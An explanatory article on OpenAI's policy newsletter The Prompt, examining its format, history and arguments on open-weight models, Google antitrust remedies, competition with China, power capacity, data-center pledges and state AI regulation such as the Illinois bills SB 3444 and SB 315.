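# The Prompt: OpenAI's policy newsletter and the positions it argues

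## What The Prompt is and how an issue is put together

The Prompt is a free newsletter about artificial intelligence policy from OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The company's Global Affairs team, which handles public policy, government relations and lobbying, writes it for policymakers and their advisers, mainly in Washington. Its full title is *The Prompt: Insights from OpenAI Global Affairs*. It has appeared on Substack, a platform for email newsletters, since about May 2025.

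Most issues mix company news with arguments about what governments should do on subjects such as Chinese competition, electricity supply and AI regulation. The newsletter is therefore a fairly continuous record of OpenAI's public positions in its own words. It is also advocacy, and OpenAI treats it that way. The company's policy page, *Our approach to public policy*, links to The Prompt directly below its entries on lobbying, partnerships and political action committees.

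Readers of the August 5, 2025 issue, OpenAI's *Open Weights and Open Gates*, could sign up for a weekly US edition, a monthly EU edition, or both. The US edition was subtitled "AI for DC". Reletter's directory listing, *The Prompt*, shows the subscriber figure only to users who upgrade their accounts. In mid-June 2026, the newsletter's five latest issues showed only 8 to 12 reactions each. Reactions are a poor guide to its influence, because people read a newsletter like this in their inboxes and a few hundred congressional staff would be a good audience for it.

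### Chris Lehane and the Global Affairs team

Chris Lehane, who leads the team, is a political strategist who served in the Clinton White House and later ran policy at Airbnb. OpenAI made him vice president of global policy in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI Names Political Veteran Lehane as Head of Global Policy*), and he is now its chief global affairs officer. He arrived with a reputation for hardball lobbying. In Transformer's profile, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a former employee recalls colleagues' shock at a press account of the tactics he had helped Silicon Valley adopt.

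The newsletter is a small part of the team's work. Lehane also signs OpenAI's formal submissions to government, such as the one addressed to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, in October 2025 (Lehane, 2025). Global Affairs is not the only OpenAI team that works on policy. In a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dean Ball described a separate Strategic Futures team that reports to the company's chief strategy officer and works on catastrophic risk, the labor market and relations between AI companies and governments. Its work includes proposals for legislation, so a position in The Prompt may have started outside Global Affairs.

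OpenAI's policy papers are longer than the newsletter and predate it. Lehane was already promoting an Economic Blueprint and an Infrastructure Blueprint in *A Race for the World*, a Brunswick Review interview held before the January 2025 announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's program with partners to build very large data centers. The team later used the newsletter to bring such papers to busier readers.

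The newsletter argues for OpenAI's proposals, but the details are in separate papers. On June 3, 2026, for example, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The newsletter then carried a short item, in *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, on one of the blueprint's three parts, which calls for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier AI. The full paper notes that frontier developers already work with CAISI on evaluations before they release a model.

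### When it began

The exact date of the first issue is unconfirmed. The best evidence is OpenAI's *The Prompt*, an undated list of issues on the website of the company's events community. "Welcome to The Prompt" appears there five places before OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front*, an issue on the Chinese company Zhipu AI that mentions the June heat in Washington. If issues came out weekly, the welcome issue would date from around May 2025. The list may not be in exact order, though, since another issue appears before the welcome issue.

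Reletter's figures support that estimate. In mid-June 2026 the directory counted 58 issues and listed the newsletter as founded "a year ago", or about one issue a week. The count may be slightly high because the team sent at least one issue twice. OpenAI's *Speeding Up Science (with link)* opens with an apology for a wrong link in the first mailing. Reletter's web address for the newsletter also contains the word "chatagi", possibly from an earlier name, ChatAGI. No title in OpenAI's own list matches it, and it could as easily be an account name someone chose when setting up the page.

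### The issue of August 5, 2025

"Open Weights and Open Gates" is a good example because it follows the standard format of the first year and contains two full arguments. It opens with a greeting and a reminder to subscribe, followed by five items, each labeled in square brackets: News, Prompt, Insight, About and Disclosure. The Zhipu issue of June 2025 has the same five labels in a slightly different order.

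The News item announced that OpenAI was releasing open-weight models that day. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, and run the model themselves. OpenAI called its models "the best and most usable open models in the world" and said they could run on a user's own computer or phone. In most of the item, OpenAI argues that Washington should be pleased with the release.

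The team argues that when many developers build on the same model, each improvement helps all the others and makes the model more attractive to the next developer. It compares this to Linux, the free operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. In its view, the country whose models spread furthest then sets the standards that others follow. A foreign government or company that picks an American model is therefore betting on American values, and the models become a form of soft power, meaning influence through attraction instead of force. The team also argues that open software creates economic benefits its maker does not capture, citing a Harvard study that put the value of all open-source software to its users at nearly $9 trillion.

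The first step is the strongest. Shared tools do attract developers, who are slow to leave tools they have learned. The step from adoption to values is weaker, because a government that downloads a model can retrain it, remove behavior it dislikes and run it on its own servers without asking OpenAI. This freedom is much of the appeal of open weights, but it also limits how far the model can spread American norms. An authoritarian state could adopt the model as readily as a democratic one.

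The next item, the Prompt, is a suggested question for ChatGPT. In June it was about the heat in Washington. In August it was how open-weight models differ from open-source ones, which the issue itself did not answer. The difference matters to the argument just before this item, because the Linux comparison and the $9 trillion figure both concern open-source software and apply only partly to open-weight models. Open-source software comes with its source code, which others can inspect, correct and merge back into a common version. An open-weight model may come without the data and code that produced it, and users' changes do not return to the original in the same way.

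The Insight item is about Google. A US federal court had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in online search, and a decision on remedies was due. An OpenAI witness had testified in the remedies phase that Google's agreements over Android and default search kept rival AI assistants off devices before a user had even switched them on. The witness had also told the court that AI products need search and real-time information, which Google controls. From this the team drew three proposals, which it wanted policymakers to consider beyond the Google case as well:

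- **Open distribution.** The court should bar a monopolist like Google from exclusive default, pre-installation and self-preferencing deals across operating systems, browsers, mobile devices and cloud services.
- **Open data.** "Legacy platforms" should either share the data they hold from large unrelated products or stop using it to train only their own AI.
- **Interoperability.** Incumbent platforms should offer standard interfaces through which any AI model can reach the necessary data, plug into apps and hand off tasks. The team's image for this was a USB port for intelligence.

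The last two items are brief. "About" advertises an event of the OpenAI Forum, the company's community for talks and discussions. "Disclosure" contains only a note that a firm called Base Three made the graphics with ChatGPT.

### Where the argument and the business coincide

All the Google proposals would help OpenAI. ChatGPT competes with Google's own assistant for the same places on phones and in browsers. Ending exclusive defaults would open those places, shared data would give OpenAI an input it lacks, and standard interfaces would let ChatGPT work inside a competitor's apps. The wording also keeps the duties away from OpenAI, because the data rule applies to legacy platforms with "unrelated" products, while ChatGPT conversations come from the AI product itself. The team wrote on behalf of "smaller innovative startups", but ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, according to an issue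 later in the same OpenAI list.

Self-interest of this kind is a reason to check the argument, but whether default agreements shut out rivals depends on contracts, payments and user behavior, not on who raises the question. Competitors are often the best witnesses to exclusion because they run into it first. Judge Amit Mehta's remedies ruling of September 2, 2025 partly supports the argument. He barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, but he left it free to pay for default placement.

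The team's omissions are more revealing than its motive. The team did not discuss the privacy of people whose data Google would have to pass to other companies. It also did not mention misuse in the News item, although developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A policymaker who read only this issue would have learned about the benefits of both policies but none of the drawbacks.

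OpenAI's market position has since moved closer to the one it criticized. In 2025 the team warned against repeating the years when Google turned its dominance in search into "an advertising empire". In an August 2026 issue, OpenAI described with evident pride a "flywheel" in which a very large user base creates openings for new businesses. One of these was advertising in ChatGPT, which had attracted tens of thousands of advertisers within six months. No court has found that OpenAI holds a monopoly, which is a large difference from Google under antitrust law. Still, if ChatGPT becomes the default that others have to get past, the 2025 proposals would be a fair test for it too.

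### How the newsletter's use changed

For the first months, the issues read mostly as the work of an anonymous team, which says many of its writers are former journalists. Named colleagues then began to contribute. In late 2025, the company's vice president of science wrote the lead item of an issue. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* carried one signed piece by Josh Achiam, the chief futurist, and another by Sasha Baker, the head of national security policy. That issue also had a short summary at the top and no suggested question for ChatGPT.

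Lehane's special editions departed further from the usual format. The first of the two discussed here, "How to Win as an AI Populist", is a personal essay of campaign advice for candidates in the 2026 midterm elections, and it includes a draft stump speech. It probably dates from December 2025, since Lehane welcomes the launch of a newsroom training program that OpenAI (2025) announced on December 17. Lehane wrote that he gave the advice in his "personal capacity", but OpenAI sent the essay to its mailing list under its own name, and readers had to work out which ideas were company policy.

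"For the first time, we're using it to endorse legislation," the team wrote in the May 2026 issue, OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility*. The issue backed two bills, a federal one on children's safety online and an Illinois one on frontier AI. Endorsing a bill is a clearer commitment than stating general principles, which leave a company room to oppose almost any particular bill. Outsiders can later compare the company's lobbying with the text it endorsed. The same issue announced OpenAI's Washington Workshop, a venue for training sessions and talks. Its intended visitors include elected officials, regulators and civil servants, much the same people the newsletter is for.

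By May a descriptive subtitle had replaced "AI for DC", and OpenAI's *Beyond The Bubble Debate*, from July, has one too. In August the team added a video in which Lehane and colleagues discussed the week's news. The labels in that issue were Policy, Perspective, Video, Weekly wrap and Disclosure, which was the only one left from the original five. In the old greeting, the team had told readers that few people understand AI well and that its own work could help them. In the new one, it promised a recap of recent updates and favorite uses of OpenAI's tools.

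On November 4, 2026, the newsletter ran another personal essay, again in the *Special Edition* format, a memo by Lehane (2026) on the part AI would play in the 2028 presidential election. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* that Politico had already published the full memo on November 2, the day before the midterms.

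## Competition with China and the case for more power and data centers

The Global Affairs team rarely sets out its whole China argument in one place. Pieced together from the newsletter and the policy papers behind it, the argument runs:

1. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.
2. The country whose AI is most widely adopted sets the standards that others follow.
3. Computing power, or "compute", decides who leads.
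4. Electricity limits how much compute a country can run.
5. The government should therefore speed up the construction of power plants, transmission lines and data centers.

China does have a 2030 goal for AI, which *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Yi-Ling Liu, Transformer, May 2026) traces to a plan that China's State Council released in 2017. Liu describes the aim as becoming "a world leader". Lehane (2025) put it more strongly in the October 2025 submission to the White House, saying that China wants to overtake the United States.

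OpenAI states the premise about standards most clearly in *Electrons Are Destiny*, its September 2025 infrastructure blueprint. The company wrote that the countries supplying AI infrastructure to others will decide the standards and norms, and will tie their partners to them in lasting alliances. This extends the soft-power case for open-weight models to chips and data centers. The blueprint links compute to electricity by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "The cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy."

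The second and third premises are in tension, because compute helps a country build the best models, but a cheaper model that is good enough may spread further. The newsletter's two main issues on China bear on this tension.

### Zhipu AI's offers to governments

"Chinese Progress at the Front", from June 2025, argues that China's progress in persuading other governments to use its AI matters just as much as its new models, which get most of the attention. The example was Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up now called Z.ai. According to OpenAI's analysts, it was offering governments and state-owned firms a national language model, private "AI-in-a-box" hardware made with the Chinese company Huawei, and advice on governing AI. The target countries were Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya.

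The team said the goal was to lock in Chinese systems and standards before American or European rivals arrived. It also described Zhipu's ties to the Chinese state, including more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment. That January, the US Commerce Department had added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations.

Zhipu's offer looks a lot like OpenAI's own. The team noted that some Chinese media called it China's answer to OpenAI for Countries, the program through which OpenAI (2025) offers governments local data centers and a customized ChatGPT. In this issue, OpenAI was therefore reporting on a company that sells the same kind of product to the same customers. That gives OpenAI a good view of the market but also a reason to make its rival look formidable. Most of the evidence is about offers, alliances and joint centers. It doesn't show how many governments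 had come to depend on Zhipu, and the team conceded that the projects were smaller than Stargate.

In a 2025 interview with Brunswick Review, OpenAI went further and called the contest "a zero-sum game", in which about $175 billion of global infrastructure funding would go to projects backed by one country or the other. But governments don't have to choose only one side. The United Arab Emirates was on Zhipu's list, yet OpenAI had announced a Stargate site there a month before the issue came out.

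### "DeepSeek at 1" and the gap in late 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that surprised many people in Washington by how close it came to American models. A year later the newsletter published an assessment, "DeepSeek at 1", by OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team. The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* reported on it the same week, and a Chinese commentator reposted the English text with notes in NetEase's *这份报告,目前是 OpenAI 内部论坛 OpenAI Forum 的第一条*.

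This piece is more careful than the Zhipu issue. The analysts called the outlook hard to forecast, but judged that the United States still led in capability, especially in science and complex reasoning. They also thought that China had made real progress in deploying models widely and cheaply, and that compute was its persistent bottleneck, evident in training delays, outages and late releases.

As evidence of deployment, the analysts cited OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of its weekly activity to nearly 30% at their 2025 peak. That is a large shift, but on only one platform. According to notes in the NetEase repost, more than half the use of open models there was role-play, while Anthropic's Claude models had over 60% of programming use.

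DeepSeek itself supports the judgment on compute. An article posted by Tufts University quotes the company as attributing part of its gap with closed models to "lower training FLOPs", meaning fewer calculations during training.

By late 2026 the first judgment still held, but by a smaller margin. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model as the number of days between its release and the earlier day when a public closed model first matched its score on a common index.

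| Model | Lag when its weights came out | Lag on December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 130 days | |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 95 days | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was thus about half as far behind at release as R1 had been. It also led the best American open-weight model, which came from Amazon, not OpenAI, by about three months. That lead matters for the soft-power case. The lag varies with the index and the period. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months for the top open-weight models since January 2026. Neither figure covers models that the labs keep private.

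The analysts had expected the 2026 contest to depend partly on which models do useful work, and they thought tools such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex were ahead in this area. That lead also looks less secure, because in August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed models.

The best Chinese model no longer undercuts every American one on price, at least when customers buy it from its maker, Moonshot. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output. That was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Since November 4, customers have also been able to download the model and run it themselves.

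Chinese labs narrowed the gap and won users while short of compute, so compute can't be the only thing that decides who leads. This doesn't refute the claim about a bottleneck, because the labs might have come closer still with more chips.

### The electron gap

Electricity is not the reason for any shortage of compute in China. According to Lehane, China added 429 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. One gigawatt is roughly enough for a small American city. OpenAI calls this difference the "electron gap", and *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), the blog version of its submission, declares that "electrons are the new oil". OpenAI asked the White House to set a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year.

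The arithmetic is simple:

- 429 ÷ 51 ≈ 8.4, so China added more than eight times as much.
- 100 ÷ 51 ≈ 1.96, so the target is nearly double what the United States added in 2024.
- 429 − 51 = 378 GW, and 429 − 100 = 329 GW. If China kept to its 2024 pace, the target would cut the yearly gap by only about 13%.

Lehane presented the target as a way to close the gap, but it would not do that. It makes more sense as an estimate of what the United States needs, and Lehane also justified it as enough to cover ordinary demand, replace retiring plants and power AI.

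Capacity is also different from electricity generated. It is the most a plant can produce at one moment. Solar panels produce nothing at night and wind turbines depend on the weather, while a nuclear plant runs almost all the time. The share of its maximum that a plant actually produces over a year is its capacity factor. Official Chinese statistics for 2024, rounded here, give both the mix of new plants and the average factor for each type:

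| Type of plant | Added by China in 2024 | Capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277 GW | 14% | 39 GW |
| Wind | 80 GW | 24% | 19 GW |
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 54 GW | 50% | 27 GW |
| Hydro | 14 GW | 38% | 5 GW |
| Nuclear | 4 GW | 88% | 4 GW |
| **Total** | **429 GW** | **22%** | **94 GW** |

China's 429 GW of new capacity amounts to about 94 GW of steady output. The American figure shrinks as well. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 30 GW of large solar plants, 5 GW of wind and 10 GW of batteries, which generate no power, among the year's additions. At typical US capacity factors of about 24% for solar and 34% for wind, and with the few new gas and nuclear units included, the US total comes to roughly 12 GW of steady output. China's additions are still nearly eight times as large, but the absolute gap falls from 378 GW to about 82 GW.

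These are estimates of what the new plants could produce in a typical year. The ratio is lower for overall electricity growth. OpenAI's September blueprint, citing the International Energy Agency, attributes more than half of global electricity growth in 2024 to China and 12% to the United States, a ratio of a little over four. The October submission blurs the two measures with the phrase "51 GW, or 12%", since 51 GW also happens to be 12% of China's 429 GW. China is well ahead on any of these measures, but "eight times" compares what the two countries built, and the difference in how much their electricity systems grew is closer to four times.

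The difference between capacity and average output also matters for the 100 GW target. That much solar capacity in the United States would average about 24 GW, while the same capacity in nuclear plants would average more than 90 GW. Data centers run day and night, so the mix of power sources, the storage and the power lines matter as much as total capacity.

The electron gap, China's lead over the United States in building power capacity, is a limited measure of AI strength. China built far more capacity but was still short of compute because it lacked advanced chips, so the gap would give it an advantage in AI only if it also solved that problem. The United States has the chips, but its AI companies struggle to find sites with enough power to run them. That shortage is a problem whatever China does, so OpenAI's case for American construction can still hold.

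Much of the American difficulty is in connecting projects to the grid and getting equipment for them. Lehane cited waits of more than two years for critical equipment and a Midwestern transmission line that took 13 years to complete. In its submission, OpenAI therefore asked for faster permits and grid connections, federal help with transmission, and a strategic reserve of materials such as copper.

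### Stargate and who gains from the race story

Stargate is OpenAI's own part in this construction. The company announced it in January 2025, committing to $500 billion and 10 GW of US capacity by 2029. Partners such as Oracle, Vantage and SB Energy develop many of the sites, and the flagship is in Abilene, Texas. In October 2025 Lehane expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of that year. The following January the company described itself as "well beyond halfway" in planned capacity, and in April it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed 10 GW. That was later than Lehane had forecast but well before the 2029 target. The capacity had been secured but was not all running, as some of the sites were still under development.

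Liu argues in Transformer that AI companies, including OpenAI, promoted the story of a race with China and profit from it. Citing The New Yorker, Liu writes that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities.) One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, Liu counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI has also used China as a reason to limit state AI laws.

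The policies OpenAI has requested would make its own expansion cheaper or faster. In its blueprint, the company backed federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and priority access to turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national security needs. A month later, Lehane asked for a manufacturing tax credit to cover AI data centers.

OpenAI is open about its commercial interest in more compute. In April 2026, it said that more compute leads to better models, more use and more revenue, which pays for more compute. It argues that the same construction also lowers the cost of AI for everyone and creates jobs. Even if it does, that doesn't settle how much taxpayers should pay for it.

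Liu also disputes the facts behind the story. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for AI, does not mention AGI, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize its compute, which a state-led effort to build AGI would need. Its priority is spreading AI through industry. This is a strong reply to the idea of a sprint toward AGI. It is weaker against the newsletter, whose two issues are mostly about the spread of Chinese AI, and "DeepSeek at 1" even discusses the AI+ plan. A government can want AI for ordinary economic reasons and still compete hard for customers abroad. (Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and also funded think tanks that shaped US policy on China.)

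### Electricity bills and host communities

The other main objection comes from people who live near data centers. They worry about higher electricity bills, water use, noise, and deals made before they hear about them. How much data centers raise bills is still disputed. Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices* (2026) reported that in some places residents may pay more for energy but less in property tax.

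OpenAI's first reply was flexible demand. Utilities build grids for the few hours when demand peaks, so a data center that cuts its use in those hours needs less new equipment. In the September 2025 blueprint, OpenAI said it was already using and designing systems that can take training runs offline at short notice. This is a good idea, but the benefit depends on what a site does, because a company can pause training more easily than it can stop answering hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. Flexible demand also somewhat weakens the case for the 100 GW target, because flexible data centers can use capacity that already exists.

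The second reply came in January 2026 with OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026), a promise to "pay our own way on energy" so that Stargate would not raise local prices. The details differ by site:

- **Wisconsin.** The developers underwrite all the investment in power infrastructure through a dedicated electricity rate.
- **Michigan.** The utility supplies the site from existing resources, and the project pays for a new battery.
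- **Texas.** SB Energy plans to build generation and storage for most of the power needed at the Milam County site.

The Texas plan addresses the worry about electricity bills most directly, because it adds new supply along with the new demand. Michigan will be a harder test because the project there will draw on existing plants. Even if it pays every cost assigned to it, such a large new customer will leave less spare power for everyone else.

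OpenAI expanded the promise into a standard in November 2026. *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced a set of commitments, the National Community Compact, and a blueprint for legislation. Deutscher (2026) lists the main terms in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. OpenAI will pay in full for electricity and grid upgrades, give financial assurances in case a project is canceled or delayed, and cut its power use when demand is high. It will not use non-disclosure agreements with local officials, except for narrow protections for security and trade secrets. It will publish construction plans and noise projections before building. It also wants lawmakers to make developers cover their electricity costs and to limit their use of non-disclosure agreements.

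The last part is the most useful because a law, unlike a voluntary promise, would also bind OpenAI's competitors and outlast a change of management. The timing is awkward, though, because OpenAI published the standard two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data centers, and after voters passed dozens of local measures against them. *OpenAI says it will protect local resources* (Moon, 2026) reports the company's claim that the pledges were in the works before the vote. The January promise makes that believable, at least for the energy terms.

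OpenAI's pledge to cover power costs applies only to future US campuses that it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). Partners own many of its sites. In Pike County, Ohio, for example, SB Energy will own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI says that SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades there, but under a separate promise. In Georgia, state rules already bar the company from passing the cost of the electrical work to existing customers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre* pointed out, so the pledge adds little there.

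OpenAI has promised an independent audit of its commitments in Georgia, and its differing figures for water use in Abilene show why one would help. In January 2026 it quoted Abilene's mayor as saying that the site would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. In April it compared the cooling system's yearly use to that of about four households. Abilene has roughly 125,000 people, so half a day's supply would last four households many years. The first figure may cover the whole site and the second only cooling. Both amounts are small for a city, but residents should be able to find out which one to expect.

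### The comparison with the Iraq war vote

In the memo that the newsletter ran on November 4, 2026, Lehane addressed Democrats who might go as far as backing a moratorium on data centers. Stanciuc reported that Lehane imagined an early event of the 2028 campaign at which a moderator asks candidates to raise their hands if they support a moratorium. In this scenario, the United States loses its lead in AI to China six months later because it lacks compute. Lehane wrote that backing the moratorium could be "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq", a vote that several Democrats were still explaining in later campaigns.

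This is a reasonable warning to candidates that a popular position can age badly, but it is a weak forecast. A halt to new construction would leave existing data centers running, so its effect on compute would build up over years. China's best models are already close enough that it might catch up within six months anyway, but a moratorium that new would be an unlikely cause. The comparison is also awkward for Lehane, because Congress voted for the Iraq war on claims about a foreign threat that turned out to be wrong.

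The memo also claimed that OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese Communist Party influence operations spreading posts in the United States that blamed AI construction for higher household electricity bills. If so, voters should know, but this isn't evidence about whether bills are rising. OpenAI treats concern about rising bills as fair in its own pledges.

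## Federal and state regulation: how the position changed between 2025 and 2026

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, but Congress usually decides how much state law a particular statute overrides. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. OpenAI has wanted something close to a ceiling for frontier AI safety since before the newsletter began, but it now offers much more in return than it did in early 2025.

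### The 2025 proposals

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI sent the White House science office its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). The first was preemption. AI companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", through a single office under the Commerce Department. The government would learn about the newest models and their risks, and participating companies would get classified threat information, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability, including relief from state laws on frontier model security.

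Lehane's main reason was the "patchwork" of 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. He added that China would benefit, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The bill count exaggerates the problem, since most bills fail. In July 2026, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* put the state totals at nearly 1,200 bills introduced and 150 enacted, or about one in eight. Even Lehane's example of a burdensome state rule, California's SB 1047, never became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

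The deal favored companies that joined, because they would escape state rules without taking on binding federal ones. Sam Altman, by contrast, had suggested federal licensing to the Senate in 2023. The White House also could not have granted the request alone, since preemption would need an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote.

Congress soon considered a blunter measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the Republican budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it early on July 1, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill*, 2025). According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, states would have had to choose between enforcing their AI laws and accepting federal money for broadband. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state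 attorneys general opposed the measure.

The vote made it unlikely that Congress would soon exempt AI companies from state law without asking for much in exchange, even though some senators probably joined the winning side once the outcome was clear. It was not a vote on OpenAI's proposal, which addressed frontier model security rather than state laws on matters such as deepfakes.

OpenAI then asked California to defer voluntarily to federal and international frameworks. In an August 11 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) urged him to treat frontier developers as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and had committed to working with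 CAISI. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day, and the newsletter covered the subject in an issue called "Harmonizing US AI Regulation".

Lehane pointed out that federal agencies, unlike states, can run tests that require classified information and national security expertise. This is a good reason to leave such tests to the federal government, but it doesn't explain why California shouldn't require companies to publish safety plans or report accidents. The proposal also relied on a company signing a framework, and it included no provision for the state to check whether the company followed it.

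### Reverse federalism

By the end of 2025, California had enacted SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act. Both laws require the largest AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. In the May 2026 Politico interview, Lehane presented such laws as part of a strategy he called "reverse federalism", in which OpenAI would encourage large states to copy one another until their laws amounted to a national standard.

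This can work because developers release the same models across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard for this reason. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports state lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market.

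Lehane told Politico that he had modeled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, especially because they did not let people sue over violations. Lehane said that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time. He also said that these Democratic states were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question was what kind of regulation they would adopt.

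### Two bills in Illinois

Illinois is a good test of that claim, because OpenAI supported two very different bills there within a few weeks. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), centered on a liability safe harbor, which shields a company from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. The safe harbor covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The AI model had to have either helped someone create or use a weapon of mass destruction or, without meaningful human involvement, done something that would be a crime if a person did it.

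To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on the model. It also must not have caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly", so a developer that was merely careless could still have qualified. The bill also let a developer meet its requirements through the EU code or an agreement with a federal agency, much as Lehane had proposed to Newsom.

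Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quoted two law professors who objected to the bill. Anat Lior said the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give companies nearly complete protection for meeting a weak requirement. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also opposed the bill. In April, OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's approach as a way to reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

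In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team wrote, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," in testimony reported in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She wrote that OpenAI had supported the bill because it would help bring state and national standards together, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

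A reader commented under the article that testifying for a bill with a liability shield is hardly neutral, and the bill's text supports this. Companies had to publish a safety protocol and a report only if they wanted the shield, and faced no penalty for publishing neither. Without the shield, SB 3444 would have done very little. OpenAI had also asked the White House for liability protection in March 2025, and the bill's sponsor had called SB 3444 "an initiative of OpenAI". Niedermeyer may have described the team's priorities accurately, but the company can't have overlooked the bill's main provision.

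That same month, the newsletter endorsed Illinois bill SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill resembles SB 53 and the RAISE Act but adds a yearly independent audit. Most of its requirements apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Protects developers from lawsuits | Puts duties on developers |
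| Published safety plan | Condition for the safe harbor | Mandatory, and the developer must follow it |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Reports of serious incidents | None | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | None for failing to publish | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Compliance by a federal route | An agreement with an agency can be enough | Only through federal standards about as strict, including on audits |

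The last row is the most relevant to the idea in the Newsom letter. Under SB 315, a company can still meet the state's requirements by following federal rules, but only if those rules are roughly equivalent, and breaking them also violates Illinois law.

Under the audit rules, the auditor may see unredacted documents, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor only checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that helped shape the bill, pointed out to Dougherty that a company could follow its plan fully and still release something risky.

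Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, after the House passed it unanimously and the Senate passed it with five votes against. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and published safety plans don't become mandatory until a year later. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It resembles the privacy laws Lehane took as his model in this respect.

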